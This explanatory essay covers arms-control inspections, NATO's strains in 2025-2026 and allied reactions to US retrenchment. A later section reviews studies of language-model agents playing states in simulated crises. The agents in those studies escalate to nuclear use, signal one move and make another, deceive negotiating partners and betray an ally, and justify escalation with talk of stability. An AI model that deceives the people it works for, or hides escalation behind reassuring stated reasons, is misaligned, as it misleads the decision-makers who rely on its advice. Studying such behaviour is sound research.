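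In January 2026 the United States announced plans to leave 66 international bodies. Only six are formal organisations by a stricter definition, but the country had left just 18 such organisations in its history, and never more than two in a year. When a powerful member leaves, it can lead others to follow. After Britain left the United Nations Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight other countries left over the next five years.

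### Inspections that reveal too much

If deep treaties need enforcement, states must first be able to detect cheating. They could in principle let each other inspect everything, but they seldom do, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) examines why. Jane Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, counts only about 225 arms-control agreements since 1713.

Inspectors may learn things that would help in a war. Suppose that if C secretly arms, A's inspectors have probability q of catching it. C gains 4 if it arms undetected and loses 6 if it is caught, so inspections deter it when 6q ≥ 4(1 − q), or q ≥ 0.4. But the more the inspectors see, the more they learn about C's weak points. If keeping the agreement is worth 5 to A, and attacking C using what its inspectors learn is worth 10q, A keeps the agreement only if q ≤ 0.5. Both states are therefore willing to keep the agreement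 when inspections would catch cheating 40 to 50 percent of the time.

Now suppose C builds its weapons beside its military headquarters, so inspections reveal more and an attack is worth 15q to A. A keeps the agreement only if q is at most one-third. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure A would then reveal too much for C to be safe. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only cheating, the two could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

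Iraq could have reassured its enemies only by making itself easier to attack. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors because it believed that the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction made Iraq look guilty, and the United States invaded in 2003.

The argument also helps explain which weapons states limit. Between the world wars, the great powers capped the number of battleships, which foreign spies could count, but did not cap armies or air forces. Britain feared that inspections of its army and air force would expose its weaknesses. During the Cold War, satellites made it possible to count missile silos without entering the other country. The hardest weapons to limit would be small ones that a state can build quickly and hide among civilian equipment, and limits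 on AI could raise the same problem.

Two things weaken the theory. First, spying worked less well between the wars than the theory implies. Downs and colleagues cite a historian who thinks the United States missed most of Japan's naval violations. Second, a government that doesn't want limits can always say inspections are too dangerous. In the 1950s, American officials blamed Soviet secrecy, though many of them preferred an arms race anyway. Telling an excuse from a real fear requires private records, such as those Coe and Vaynman use, and even these may be hard to interpret.

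Political upheaval may make a deal easier, even though new leaders often break old promises. In her book, Vaynman argues that when a state that was sure its rival would cheat becomes less certain because the rival's politics have changed, it may take a chance on an agreement if the inspections are strong. She gives the INF Treaty as an example. American officials were unsure what to make of the Soviet Union's new leaders, and Soviet advisers had noticed President Reagan's political troubles.

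### When better rules are enough

The best evidence that treaty design matters comes from oil tankers, because the rules changed much more than the interests of those bound by them. From 1954, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea. Few governments could monitor the open ocean, and Downs and colleagues report discharges of three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978, governments agreed to require separate tanks for ballast water, so that ships would no longer pump it out mixed with oil. Inspectors could see the tanks in port, and port authorities could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Owners had strong financial reasons not to fit the tanks, yet almost all complied.

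For tankers, inspection became easier and the penalty larger at the same time, so we can't say which mattered more. Both depended on tankers having to enter ports. A government that fears invasion may value the weapon it gave up more than anything it needs from the treaty's other members. Finland could leave the landmine ban and remain on good terms with nearly all its partners, several of whom were leaving too. Nobody suspected it of cheating, so better monitoring would not have kept it in. A penalty large enough to do so would have meant punishing a friendly state for preparing to defend itself.

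## NATO under strain in 2025 and 2026

Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty commits NATO's 32 members to treat an attack on one of them as an attack on all, but it does not oblige any of them to send troops (Cook, 2026, *NATO chief downplays US military cutbacks as top commander makes backup plans*). NATO's protection therefore depends largely on what its members and Russia expect the United States to do, since the US has by far the biggest armed forces in the alliance. During 2025 and 2026, President Trump repeatedly gave them reason to doubt that the US would help.

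### Spending, Greenland and the Strait of Hormuz

In June 2025, at a summit in The Hague, NATO's members promised to raise defence and security spending to 5 percent of GDP by 2035, including 3.5 percent for core defence. American presidents had complained about allied spending since 1953, when Eisenhower warned that "the American well can run dry". Trump got larger increases from the allies than most of his predecessors did, and all 32 members now meet the 2 percent target NATO set in 2014. James Lindsay, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026), gives Trump much of the credit, but says Russia's invasion of Ukraine also gave allies a reason to spend more.

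Trump also wanted Greenland, an autonomous territory of Denmark, a NATO member. In January 2026 he threatened tariffs on eight European allies over the island, then dropped the threat after meeting Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, at Davos. Fakti.bg's *Trump: We discussed the future of US troops in Europe in detail* reports that on 22 September the United States, Denmark and Greenland signed an agreement that gives American forces wider rights of access, basing and overflight but leaves the island Danish. NATO could do little to protect Denmark in this dispute, because its defence guarantee relies on the United States, which was making the demand.

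On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran without consulting NATO. Some allies refused to let American forces use their bases for the war, as 24 Chasa's *САЩ проверява мнението на НАТО преди да промени военното си присъствие* reports. Many also declined to help reopen the Strait of Hormuz, through which Gulf states ship their oil. On 1 April Trump spoke of his "disgust with NATO" and said he was "absolutely" considering leaving it.

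A 2023 law bars a president from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. The courts have never settled whether Congress can impose such a limit. Lindsay thinks the legal question matters less than it seems, because an alliance deters attack only if members and adversaries believe its promises. French President Macron made the same point the day after Trump's remarks, warning that daily doubts about a commitment empty the alliance of its substance.

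The allies' refusal over Hormuz did not break the NATO treaty, which has never required members to join one another's wars. The United States has not acted as if it did. Eisenhower refused to rescue French forces at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, and two years later he forced Britain and France to withdraw from Egypt. Researchers who judge allies by the text of their treaties would not count either the refusal over Hormuz or Italy's neutrality in 1914 as a broken promise.

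The refusal looks partly like free-riding, since every country that buys oil would gain from an open strait. But governments that had opposed the war also had reason to fear entrapment in it. The quarrel still damaged NATO. *Rubio ratchets up pressure on NATO at key summit* (Noury, 2026) reports that by late May US Secretary of State Marco Rubio was questioning the alliance's relevance.

### American cuts and a questionnaire

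Meanwhile, the United States had begun reducing its forces in Europe. Miller, Edelman and Slocombe report in *Europes crumbling defenses* that it announced the withdrawal of about 1,000 troops from Romania in October 2025 and cancelled the deployment of a unit with new hypersonic missiles in May 2026. In April 2026 the Pentagon announced that about 5,000 troops would leave Germany. American media described this as punishment for German comments on the Iran war, according to Glavcom's *США оцінили «лояльність» союзників?*.

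In May the Pentagon suddenly cancelled the deployment of 4,000 soldiers to Poland, but Trump later promised to send 5,000, according to Newsinfo.ru's *Уход войск США из Европы без оглядки на союзников*. Some in Warsaw thought he changed course partly because Poland had reminded Washington that it was a model ally that bought American weapons.

On 3 June the United States told its allies that in a crisis it would no longer supply an aircraft carrier, refuelling aircraft or dozens of the fighter jets it had promised. Miller and colleagues, citing the New York Times, describe these changes as withdrawals from Europe, but Rutte said they concerned what each ally would provide if NATO activated its defence plans, not where forces were based. American nuclear weapons would stay in Europe.

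Two weeks later the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, opened a six-month review of the roughly 80,000 American troops in Europe and rebuked the allies as he did so (Associated Press, *Hegseth's Brussels broadside*, 2026). That summer the Pentagon sent each allied capital a questionnaire, which Bloomberg revealed on 14 August. The Pentagon asked whether each ally had been "publicly supportive" of Trump's foreign policy, had restricted the use of American bases, or had publicly opposed rules that hinder contracts with American firms, according to excerpts in Daalder's *This is How NATO Dies* (2026).

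The review was due to finish in December 2026, but Washington has postponed the results until 2027. Fakti.bg's *Rutte: It is logical for the US to review its troop presence in Europe* describes reports in November that the cuts might be much smaller than allies had feared. On 25 November, after talks with Rutte in Florida, Trump again complained that Europeans had not been very helpful over Iran, but suggested that the Greenland agreement had softened his view.

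NATO's foreign ministers met in Brussels on 2 December. Rubio told them that NATO was stronger than two years earlier, according to Antena 3's *Rubio deschide reuniunea miniștrilor de externe NATO cu un avertisment sumbru*. Germany announced it would raise defence spending above 5 percent of GDP. But the ministers could not agree whether to shoot down Russian missiles and drones over Ukraine, as Entrevue's *NATO: Foreign Ministers Divided on Intercepting Russian Missiles Over Ukraine* reports.

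Arab News' *Rubio attends NATO meeting amid rising frustration over US handling of Ukraine war* reports diplomats saying that uncertainty about American support was keeping European governments from requesting consultations under Article 4 of the treaty, despite Russian threats and drone incursions. If so, a less visible sign of strain is that some governments have stopped using the alliance's procedures for fear of what they might learn about American support.

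### The argument over American withdrawal

The administration calls its plan "NATO 3.0". Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, presents it as a return to the Cold War alliance, in which European members kept strong armies of their own. He says that in a second period, after the Cold War, Europe disarmed, joined distant operations and came to depend too heavily on American money and forces (Taussig 2026, *NATO 3.0*). Under the plan, Europe would take over its own conventional defence. The United States would keep its nuclear guarantee and provide limited support, freeing forces for the Pacific and the Western Hemisphere.

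Colby also argues that Europe benefits from American operations elsewhere. *US defense review presses NATO allies to prove they are taking the lead in Europe* (Cook, 2026) quotes him as saying that Europe has an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from Iran, and that American forces need predictable access to bases and airspace. On this view, an ally that accepts American protection but closes its bases in a crisis is not doing its share, however much it spends on defence.

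Brookings' *How can a ‘Europeanized NATO’ defend Europe with reduced American support?* (2026) judges that Europe is broadly on track to replace the conventional forces the United States will withdraw. But much of the equipment on the June list is scarce in Europe, so Europe's success depends heavily on how fast the Americans leave.

Others think the administration has hardly begun to withdraw. In *Stop bargaining with Europe, start leaving*, Friedman and Graefrath (2026) argue that Trump's harsh words hide how little the American military position in Europe has changed. Writing in May for Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a smaller American role abroad, they doubted that the troops would leave Germany and expected any that did to move to a neighbouring country. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the United States should withdraw even if Europe doesn't spend more on defence,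 partly to reduce the risk of being drawn into a European war.

Miller and colleagues argue that withdrawal would weaken deterrence in Europe and America's partnerships everywhere else, and might put American territory at risk. American operations against Iran relied on a large military presence in Europe, according to RAND's *How to Deliver on NATO 3.0* (2026). An administration that wants both fewer troops in Europe and freedom to fight in the Middle East may have to choose between them. Withdrawal would probably shrink American influence too. In *Will American Power in Europe Run Out?*, Besch and Varma (2026) find that European governments are already trying to reduce their exposure to American politics wherever they can.

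Taussig accepts much of the administration's argument about burden-sharing but thinks its other policies have undermined that argument. A government that asks allies to plan a ten-year military build-up together needs them to trust its own plans. The demand for Greenland, the uncoordinated troop movements and the threats to leave NATO made those plans harder to trust.

### How four allies would probably respond

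*Anticipating Allies’ Responses to U.S. Retrenchment from Europe*, published in October 2026 by the American research organisation RAND, examines what France, Germany, Poland and the United Kingdom would do if the United States withdrew further from Europe but stayed in NATO. The researchers drew on historical cases, reviewed official documents and public debates from 2025 and 2026, and interviewed policymakers and experts in mid-2025.

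If the United States withdrew gradually and in consultation with its allies, the researchers expect all four to try to keep their remaining security and economic ties with it. An abrupt, large withdrawal would leave gaps that Russia might exploit, and allies might conclude that Washington no longer cared about their safety. Britain, Germany and Poland would then probably move faster from American weapons to European or domestic ones. In the short run, though, they might have to buy more American equipment because they would need weapons immediately.

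The four would differ in other ways, according to RAND's *How the United States Retrenches Matters* (2026). Poland is the most likely to raise defence spending further, and might consider acquiring its own nuclear weapons. Germany is somewhat likely to spend more, especially if the money helps its economy. France and Britain already struggle to pay for their promises, and might cut military missions outside Europe. The researchers expect none of the four to align with Russia or China, regardless of how the United States leaves.

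They also think allies might share less intelligence with the United States if it sought better relations with Russia while neglecting European security, for fear that it would pass secrets on. *Europe's Defense Dilemma* (Fix and Fiott, 2026) reports that the United States suspended intelligence cooperation with Ukraine in October 2026, including early warnings of ballistic missiles.

These forecasts are more reliable for a gradual withdrawal than for an abrupt one. *Balancing Act*, an earlier RAND study, examined how West Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan reacted to limited American cuts in the 1960s and 1970s. They tended to spend more, work more closely with their neighbours and stay aligned with the United States. However, South Korea also began a nuclear weapons programme, which it abandoned under American pressure. RAND cautioned that these cases could not show what would follow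 a more dramatic change. The interviews for the new study also took place before the Greenland crisis of January 2026, the Iran war and the questionnaire, so the officials may have become less trusting since.

Elections could also upset the forecasts. In France, Marine Le Pen and Jean-Luc Mélenchon both want to take the country out of NATO's integrated command.

### What the public on each side expects

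Europeans have lost a lot of trust in the United States. Smeltz's *Transatlantic Publics Lose Confidence That Allies Will Help in Event of Attack* reports Pew Research Center surveys that asked whether the United States was a reliable partner.

| Country | Reliable partner, 2022 | Reliable partner, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 88% | 41% |
| Poland | 85% | 57% |
| Germany | 83% | 39% |
| Sweden | 83% | 31% |
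| United Kingdom | 82% | 49% |
| Italy | 73% | 34% |
| Spain | 68% | 31% |
| France | 62% | 27% |
| Hungary | 59% | 65% |

A separate survey by the European Council on Foreign Relations found that majorities in all 14 NATO countries it polled thought the United States would not defend them. The Pew figures may exaggerate the effect of recent events, since 2022 was the year Russia invaded Ukraine and the United States led the response. Europeans have not turned against NATO itself. Across 13 member countries, including the United States, a median of 65 percent still view it favourably.

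Most Americans still support NATO. *Strong Bipartisan Support for NATO Ahead of 2026 Summit* (Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,038 adults in which 68 percent wanted to maintain or increase the American commitment, down from a peak of 81 percent in 2022. But only 47 percent were confident that European allies would help defend the United States, compared with 62 percent a year earlier.

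Hoff reports in *Americans are not giving up on NATO, but they expect Europe to do its share* that 72 percent of Americans in a Reagan Institute survey would support using force if a NATO ally were attacked. Among Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement, 69 percent would support it, yet 63 percent favour leaving NATO. A president who abandoned an ally under attack might therefore face an audience cost even among his own supporters, whereas leaving the treaty in peacetime would mostly anger people who already oppose him. Some respondents who say they would support using force may also change their minds once soldiers are dying.

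The most common view on both sides of the Atlantic is that relations will improve under a new American president. That gives governments a reason to wait before breaking ties, but it doesn't help an ally that needs protection before then.

### Pacts alongside NATO

Some members are also making defense arrangements outside NATO. On 7 August 2026 Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Pakistan signed the Mecca Joint Defense Agreement, under which an attack on one counts as an attack on all. Turkish officials said the agreement complements NATO and leaves Turkey's existing obligations unchanged (Kirikcioglu, *Türkiye, Saudi Arabia, Pakistan sign joint defense agreement at Mecca summit*, 2026). Outsiders can't easily check this because the signatories have not published the full text (PISM, *The Saudi-Turkish-Pakistani Mecca Agreement*, 2026).

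The Iran war helps to explain the timing of the Mecca defense pact. Iran and its allies had been firing on Gulf states since February. Dzulhisham argues in *A New Alliance in the Middle East?* that these attacks made the Gulf states reconsider their reliance on American guarantees. New Lines Magazine's *Fearing Iran, Saudi Arabia Looks To Draw Turkey and Nuclear-Armed Pakistan Closer* (2026) argues that Saudi Arabia needs the pact more than its partners do, and that the pact is serious for now but unlikely to last as NATO has. Observers in DW's *Which country is the new Mecca defense pact targeting?* (2026) doubt that the three countries would fight for one another at all.

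Other side agreements conflict less with NATO. Sweden, for example, has said it will send a Patriot air-defence battery and about 100 personnel to Poland. France and Greece renewed a mutual assistance pact in April 2026, but Defence24's *NATO's stability in the age of micro-alliances and internal turbulence* notes that many read it as protection against Turkey, which is also a NATO member. These pacts resemble the diversification that Narang and LeVeck describe, but they offer less protection if the new partners also rely on the United States.

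### How well the four explanations fit

The economic theory of alliances predicts both the unequal burdens that allies have long complained about and that Europe will spend more as America does less. In the earlier example, Big Atlantis bought 9 units of defence and Little Atlantis bought none. If Big Atlantis cut its purchases to 4, Little Atlantis would buy 2, because it wants a total of 6. The allies would share the burden more evenly but have 6 units of defence instead of 9. If a nearby war then doubled the value that Little Atlantis placed on each unit, it would buy 5, bringing the total back to 9.

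European allies and Canada raised defence spending by $139 billion in 2025, before the United States had withdrawn much. They may have been responding to cuts they expected or to Russia, and the totals don't show which. Differences between countries suggest that Russia matters a good deal. Poland, which borders Russia and Ukraine, has more than doubled its defence spending since 2014 and aims to reach 5 percent of GDP this year.

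American pressure probably helped too, although Olson and Zeckhauser thought such pressure was ineffective. They doubted that a large ally could credibly threaten to leave, but Trump's open dislike of NATO made the threat easier to believe. In January 2025 a paper for Defense Priorities predicted that making protection conditional would work best on allies that took the threat of abandonment seriously and faced a dangerous neighbour. The drawback is that the same threat may lead Russia to doubt that the United States would defend its allies.

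Realists think the main cause of the strain is that the United States now worries more about China, while Europe worries more about Russia. This explanation fits the administration's stated strategy and the split over Iran, but it fits the timing less well. Russia has become more threatening to Europe since 2022, and The Brussels Times' *NATO shifts strategy as Russia’s threat reshapes Euro-Atlantic security landscape* reports that in December 2026 Rutte said all allies saw it as a long-term threat. American policy changed sharply in 2025 with the change of president, although the balance of power stayed the same. Realists can reply, as Walt does, that the treaty's survival proves little.

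Institutionalists would have expected NATO's staff, joint plans and regular meetings to sustain it through a bad period, and so far they have. At the Ankara summit in July 2026 the allies reaffirmed Article 5, and NATO's commander began looking for replacements for the American forces on the June list. But these institutions did not make the United States consult its allies before attacking Iran. The questionnaire also shows the danger of linking issues. By tying troop levels to arms contracts and support over Iran, the Pentagon allowed disputes in those areas to weaken an agreement about defending Europe.

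Bargaining theory best explains the threats to leave. The United States would lose less than Europe if NATO collapsed, so it can demand better terms, and it has obtained higher spending and wider rights in Greenland. Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, argues that the questionnaire puts the other 31 members in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two allies compete to host an American force. Hosting all of it is worth 4 to a country, and sharing it is worth 2 to each. Either ally can offer a concession, such as buying American weapons, that reduces its gain by 1.

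| | B refuses | B concedes |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A concedes** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each ally does better by conceding, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had refused. Some allies have already offered Washington better terms for hosting its troops, according to Glavcom's summary of Reuters reporting. But the dilemma doesn't affect all 31 allies equally. An ally that valued the whole force at only 1 would refuse, and RAND similarly expects France to be less willing than Poland or Britain to make concessions for American favour.

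The example also assumes that the United States rewards concessions as promised. A NATO source told Reuters that Trump or Hegseth could, within 20 minutes, reverse anything Colby said. If the United States rewarded a concession less than half the time, and otherwise divided the force equally between the two allies, neither ally would gain by conceding. Frequent reversals therefore weaken the administration's bargaining position as well as its allies' trust.

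## How AI models behave when they play states

Researchers cannot run experiments on governments, so some study AI systems that play states in games and simulated crises. These systems are language model agents, which are built on a large language model and choose actions as well as write text. Researchers can run hundreds of games, change one condition at a time and read the reasons an agent writes before each move.

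### Attack or do nothing

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, set copies of the same model against each other. In each period, two players chose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as either attacked. Outcomes were ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma, so attacking a passive opponent was best and being attacked while passive was worst. Games without an attack stopped after ten periods, but the players knew only that the number of periods was uncertain.

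Three other versions each changed one thing. One added a third player, one told the agents that the game would last exactly ten periods, and one let them send public messages. Each of the four models played the original and the three other versions 20 times each, for a total of 320 games. The table shows how many ended in war.

| Version | GPT-5 | Gemini | GPT-5 Mini | Sonnet | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
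| Two players, unknown end | 95% | 90% | 75% | 0% | 65% |
| Three players | 100% | 100% | 95% | 30% | 81.3% |
| Known end | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Messages allowed | 90% | 50% | 30% | 0% | 42.5% |

War was more frequent with a third player partly because there was one more agent that could start it. Two copies of GPT-5 Mini went to war 75 percent of the time, which is what would happen if each attacked half the time. Three such copies would all hold back only one time in eight, so they would go to war 87.5 percent of the time even if none of them had become more aggressive. For the four models together, this reasoning predicts a rise from 65 to about 71 percent. The actual rise was ten points larger, which suggests that some agents did become readier to attack. Most of that difference comes from Sonnet, which never attacked in the two-player game.

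All 80 games with a known last period ended in war, 60 of them in the first period. This looks like the unravelling of cooperation that game theory predicts when players know which round is the last. Gemini wrote out the argument, working back from the tenth period to conclude that it should attack at once.

But the argument doesn't quite fit this game, because an attack ends the game and any further gains from peace. In the usual repeated prisoner's dilemma, play continues after someone cheats. Suppose payoffs add up over time, and a period of peace is worth 3 to each player and mutual attack 1. In the ninth period, a player that expects its opponent to wait now and attack in the tenth gets 3 + 1 = 4 by waiting. It will attack if a surprise attack is worth 5, but wait if one is worth only 3.5, in which case peace can last until the final period. Chupilkin gave the agents a ranking of results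 without saying how much each was worth, so they couldn't have known which case applied. They may have been repeating a textbook result for a slightly different game.

### What messages change

Wars fell from 65 to 42.5 percent when agents could talk, but most of the drop came before any agent had read a message, so it can't be due to trust built by reading them. Agents couldn't read each other's messages until the second period, and 33 of the 34 wars in that version began in the first. Knowing that it could talk, or writing a peaceful message of its own, may have made an agent less likely to attack.

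Later messages could make little difference to whether peace lasted, because games that were still peaceful after the first period almost always stayed that way. Without messages, 28 of 29 such games stayed peaceful to the end, compared with 46 of 47 with messages. Some of the messages were inventive. One GPT-5 agent proposed that either side should announce an attack a turn ahead, so that neither would have to fear a surprise.

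*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) is a better test of how reading a message affects play, because its agents saw each other's messages before every move. "Cheap talk" is the game theorists' term for messages that don't directly change the payoffs and don't bind anyone. Four small models played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, a game with the same payoff ranking as chicken, and a game called Harmony, in which cooperating is always better. Some of the 19,200 pairs were given a story about international relations, and others were given stories about business, friends or the environment.

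Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8 percent of the time without messages and 18.9 percent of the time with messages. They also cooperated more with messages, by 18 to 23 percentage points depending on the game.

Much of the change in these averages comes from two models, Qwen and Granite, which without messages switched actions in over 90 percent of rounds, even in Harmony. Messages therefore seem to have reduced habitual switching more than they resolved a conflict of interest. In the other two models, Gemma and Falcon, switching fell by only 14.5 and 8.3 points, and in a few settings messages increased it. Lorè and colleagues also measured whether agents repeated their last action, not whether they kept their promises, so an agent that promised peace and cheated in every round would count as perfectly stable.

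### Signals and actions in a nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) examines the gap between what models say they will do and what they do. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games in all. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and an actual move, which didn't have to match. Each model had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities.

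GPT-5.2 did what it had signalled about 75 percent of the time, Claude 72 percent and Gemini 50 percent. Claude's signals matched its moves 84 percent of the time when it took minor steps, but when it moved into the lower range of nuclear action, it went further than it had announced 70 percent of the time. Its opponents could see this record and still failed to adjust.

Deadlines changed the models' behaviour sharply. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it used them every time and won 75 percent. In one game, it reasoned that it was behind, had no later turn in which to recover, and would certainly lose without a nuclear strike. Claude won all its games against other models when there was no deadline, but only a third when there was one.

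The deadlines came with different stories, however, which may explain some of this effect. In one scenario, the agents were told that only decisive nuclear action could save them, and in another that defeat would destroy their country and that "all options must be considered". The deadline's effect is easier to separate from the story's in a race for mineral deposits, which didn't threaten anyone's survival. Whoever held more territory at turn 15 would win everything, and GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons in both its games.

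The scoring also encouraged escalation, because each turn moved territory toward the side that had taken the more extreme action. At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and no agent chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Payne takes this as a sign that the models lack the human taboo on nuclear use. That may be right, but the scoring could also have led the models to escalate if they tracked which moves gained territory.

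In one scenario, three allies were watching the dispute and would reconsider their commitments if the leader backed down. Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening cities in a 16-turn game. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. Nobody played the allies, and the agents learned from their instructions that they would lose allies if they backed down. The games therefore show how models respond to that belief, not whether real allies would leave.

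Payne also concludes that high mutual credibility sped up escalation. Two copies of Claude, which believed each other's threats, reached the nuclear stage in turn 4 and finished in turn 7. Payne suggests that each expected the other to act, and so hurried to escalate further instead of backing down. The evidence comes from three games in which a model played itself, and the results are mixed. Two copies of GPT-5.2 found each other just as credible but never used a nuclear weapon. Two copies of Gemini, which did not trust each other's signals, reached the nuclear stage in turn 1.

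Another of Payne's findings is better supported. In the games without deadlines, opponents believed GPT-5.2 when it signalled restraint, and they took advantage of it. So a player's reputation for meaning what it says doesn't deter opponents if it says it will hold back.

### Pressure inside an alliance

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) simulated the Greenland crisis, a dispute between allies. Eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in games of five rounds. Each player chose from eight actions, four of which counted as escalation: military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive public statements and threats to leave an alliance.

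In the English-language games, the models chose to escalate 10.7 percent of the time under neutral instructions and 28.6 percent of the time when the instructions presented American coercion as a real possibility. All eight models moved in the same direction, but on the paper's combined index of escalation, lying and norm-breaking, Kimi K2.6's score rose about twelve times as much as Claude Opus 4.7's.

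Instructions that stressed international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future produced an escalation rate of 10.9 percent. Adl and Williams conclude that legal arguments can offset coercive framing, but they tested the legal and coercive instructions in separate games, so the comparison shows only that legal language on its own left escalation near its normal level.

They also expected more escalation when Russia's instructions told it to act as a spoiler. Their reasoning starts from the problem of standing up to an alliance's strongest member. Suppose, with our own numbers, that doing so carries a total burden of 12, split equally among the allies that take part, and that each ally values taking part at 3 and staying quiet at 1. An ally that joins five others bears a burden of 2, which leaves it with 1, the same as staying quiet. It therefore gains by joining only if at least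 six others take part. A spoiler that makes allies expect fewer partners could stop all of them from acting.

Instead, escalation fell from 22.2 percent with an ordinary Russia to 16.1 percent with Russia as a spoiler. Adl and Williams suggest that an open troublemaker gave the other players a reason to unite around restraint. The simulation can't really test this, because one agent played all of NATO and had no fellow members to wait for. The percentages also combine the choices of all six players, including Russia and the United States, so they don't show whether the allies united.

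A more basic problem is that some of the data may not come from real AI models. The paper reports 3,604 completed games, but its own check of response times, lengths and costs confirmed only 2,185 files as the work of real models. The check labelled 1,160 files as the output of a stand-in program and 270 as uncertain. The main English results appear to include 387 of these doubtful files, 15 percent of the English total.

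If the doubtful files were spread evenly across the games, and always showed escalation under coercive instructions but never under neutral ones, they would explain only 15 points of the 18-point rise, so the coercive wording probably had some real effect. But they could explain all of the six-point fall with Russia as a spoiler. They also undermine a claim that three of the models could sometimes win concessions over Greenland without coercion. Of the 58 games where this happened, 49 were in Danish or Chinese, and the check confirmed no game in either language as real.

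### Agreements that players can break

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with people in a four-player game. The players fought over 12 territories, and each player had a secret goal of holding two particular regions. They could see only the territory they held or bordered, and could negotiate in private. Nothing enforced the deals, and only one player could win, so everyone knew that any partnership would eventually end. Forty university students and staff played 82 games, with one person facing three AI opponents in each game. Six AI models then played from the same starting positions without humans.

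The agents kept 70.2 percent of their agreements and the humans 65.4 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept 77.7 percent, significantly more than the humans. The paper's abstract describes humans as significantly less reliable than AI agents in general, but the results support that only for Gemini.

Humans also promised less. Their deals contained 1.5 agreements on average, compared with 2.3 for the agents, and they promised troops to an opponent about a sixth as often. Unlike democracies that sign only limited alliances, they did not keep a larger share of their promises. Their caution may still have helped them, as they won 41.5 percent of their games, compared with 22 percent for the average agent and 44.6 percent for Gemini.

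Judging by their private notes, the agents deceived their partners in 20.2 percent of negotiations, and Gemini did so in 31.2 percent. O'Neill and colleagues had no such notes for the humans, so we don't know whether people lied more or less. Gemini could deceive often and still keep most of its agreements because many lies are about a player's aims rather than what it has agreed to do. In one game, an agent hid from its ally that they both wanted the same region, worked with that ally for much of the game, then betrayed it on the last turn to win.

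The agents' honesty also depended on their instructions. When the researchers told agents to deceive where necessary, their win rate rose from 22.2 to 32.7 percent. Agents that couldn't negotiate had a win rate of only 12.3 percent, so making deals helped even though any agent could break them.

### What simulated states can show

If AI models chose as people do, researchers could use them as cheap substitutes for human players. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) tested whether they do, using four crisis exercises written for students, three of them about international politics. Six models received the same briefings and options as the students. Their choices matched the students' 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so random picks would have matched 17 to 33 percent of the time,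 and most of the models did little better than that in the second round.

Agreement was lowest in an exercise about the Arctic and Greenland. But only one group of students decided for each state, and a second group might have disagreed with the first almost as often. The students were also not officials. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

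The models in Solopova and colleagues' exercises mostly explained their choices in terms of stability, coordination and reducing risk. Yet all six chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, so a reader who saw only the explanations might have missed the escalation.

It's also hard to say that any model has a fixed character. Sonnet was the most peaceful model in Chupilkin's games, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the least escalatory in Adl and Williams' simulation. But in Payne's open-ended crises, Claude Sonnet 4 won by escalating more than its opponents. GPT-5 was the most warlike model in Chupilkin's games, while GPT-5.2 was the most restrained in Payne's crises until it had a deadline. Both the model versions and the games differed, so either could explain these results. All of these models are older than the strongest ones now available, which may behave differently.

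The agents were also trained on the theories that the games are supposed to test. When Chupilkin's agents knew which round would be the last, they reasoned backward from it in 27 percent of their private notes, compared with 1 percent in the basic game. If agents trained on game theory textbooks behave as the textbooks predict, this is weak evidence that governments would. A game in which the textbook answer is wrong would be more informative, such as a version of Chupilkin's known-end game with payoffs that make waiting worthwhile. The notes are also imperfect evidence, because an agent's written reasons may not be what produced its choice.

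None of these games included voters, a change of government or the deaths of a country's own soldiers. Chupilkin accepts that such results are not direct evidence about states and recommends using them to find ideas worth testing elsewhere.

They are better evidence about the AI systems themselves. If a foreign ministry wanted advice from a model, it could simulate the same crisis with and without a deadline, and with neutral and threatening wording, and see whether the advice changed. It would have to test the exact model and instructions it meant to use, and repeat the test whenever either changed.

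## Whether AI could divide states that need to act together

In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Disrupt Alliances* (Carnegie Endowment, August 2017), the security analyst Tomas Valasek warned that AI could help an enemy break up an alliance as well as fight it. He imagined an enemy releasing a doctored copy of a radio message that one ally was using as evidence, so that the other allies stopped trusting the original. The enemy might also release a fake video of an allied leader criticising the war just as it advanced, and gain ground while the allies worked out whether the video was real. Valasek also expected attacks on allied computer networks to improve, and thought governments might hesitate to join a war fought by machines because voters would blame them for deaths they couldn't control.

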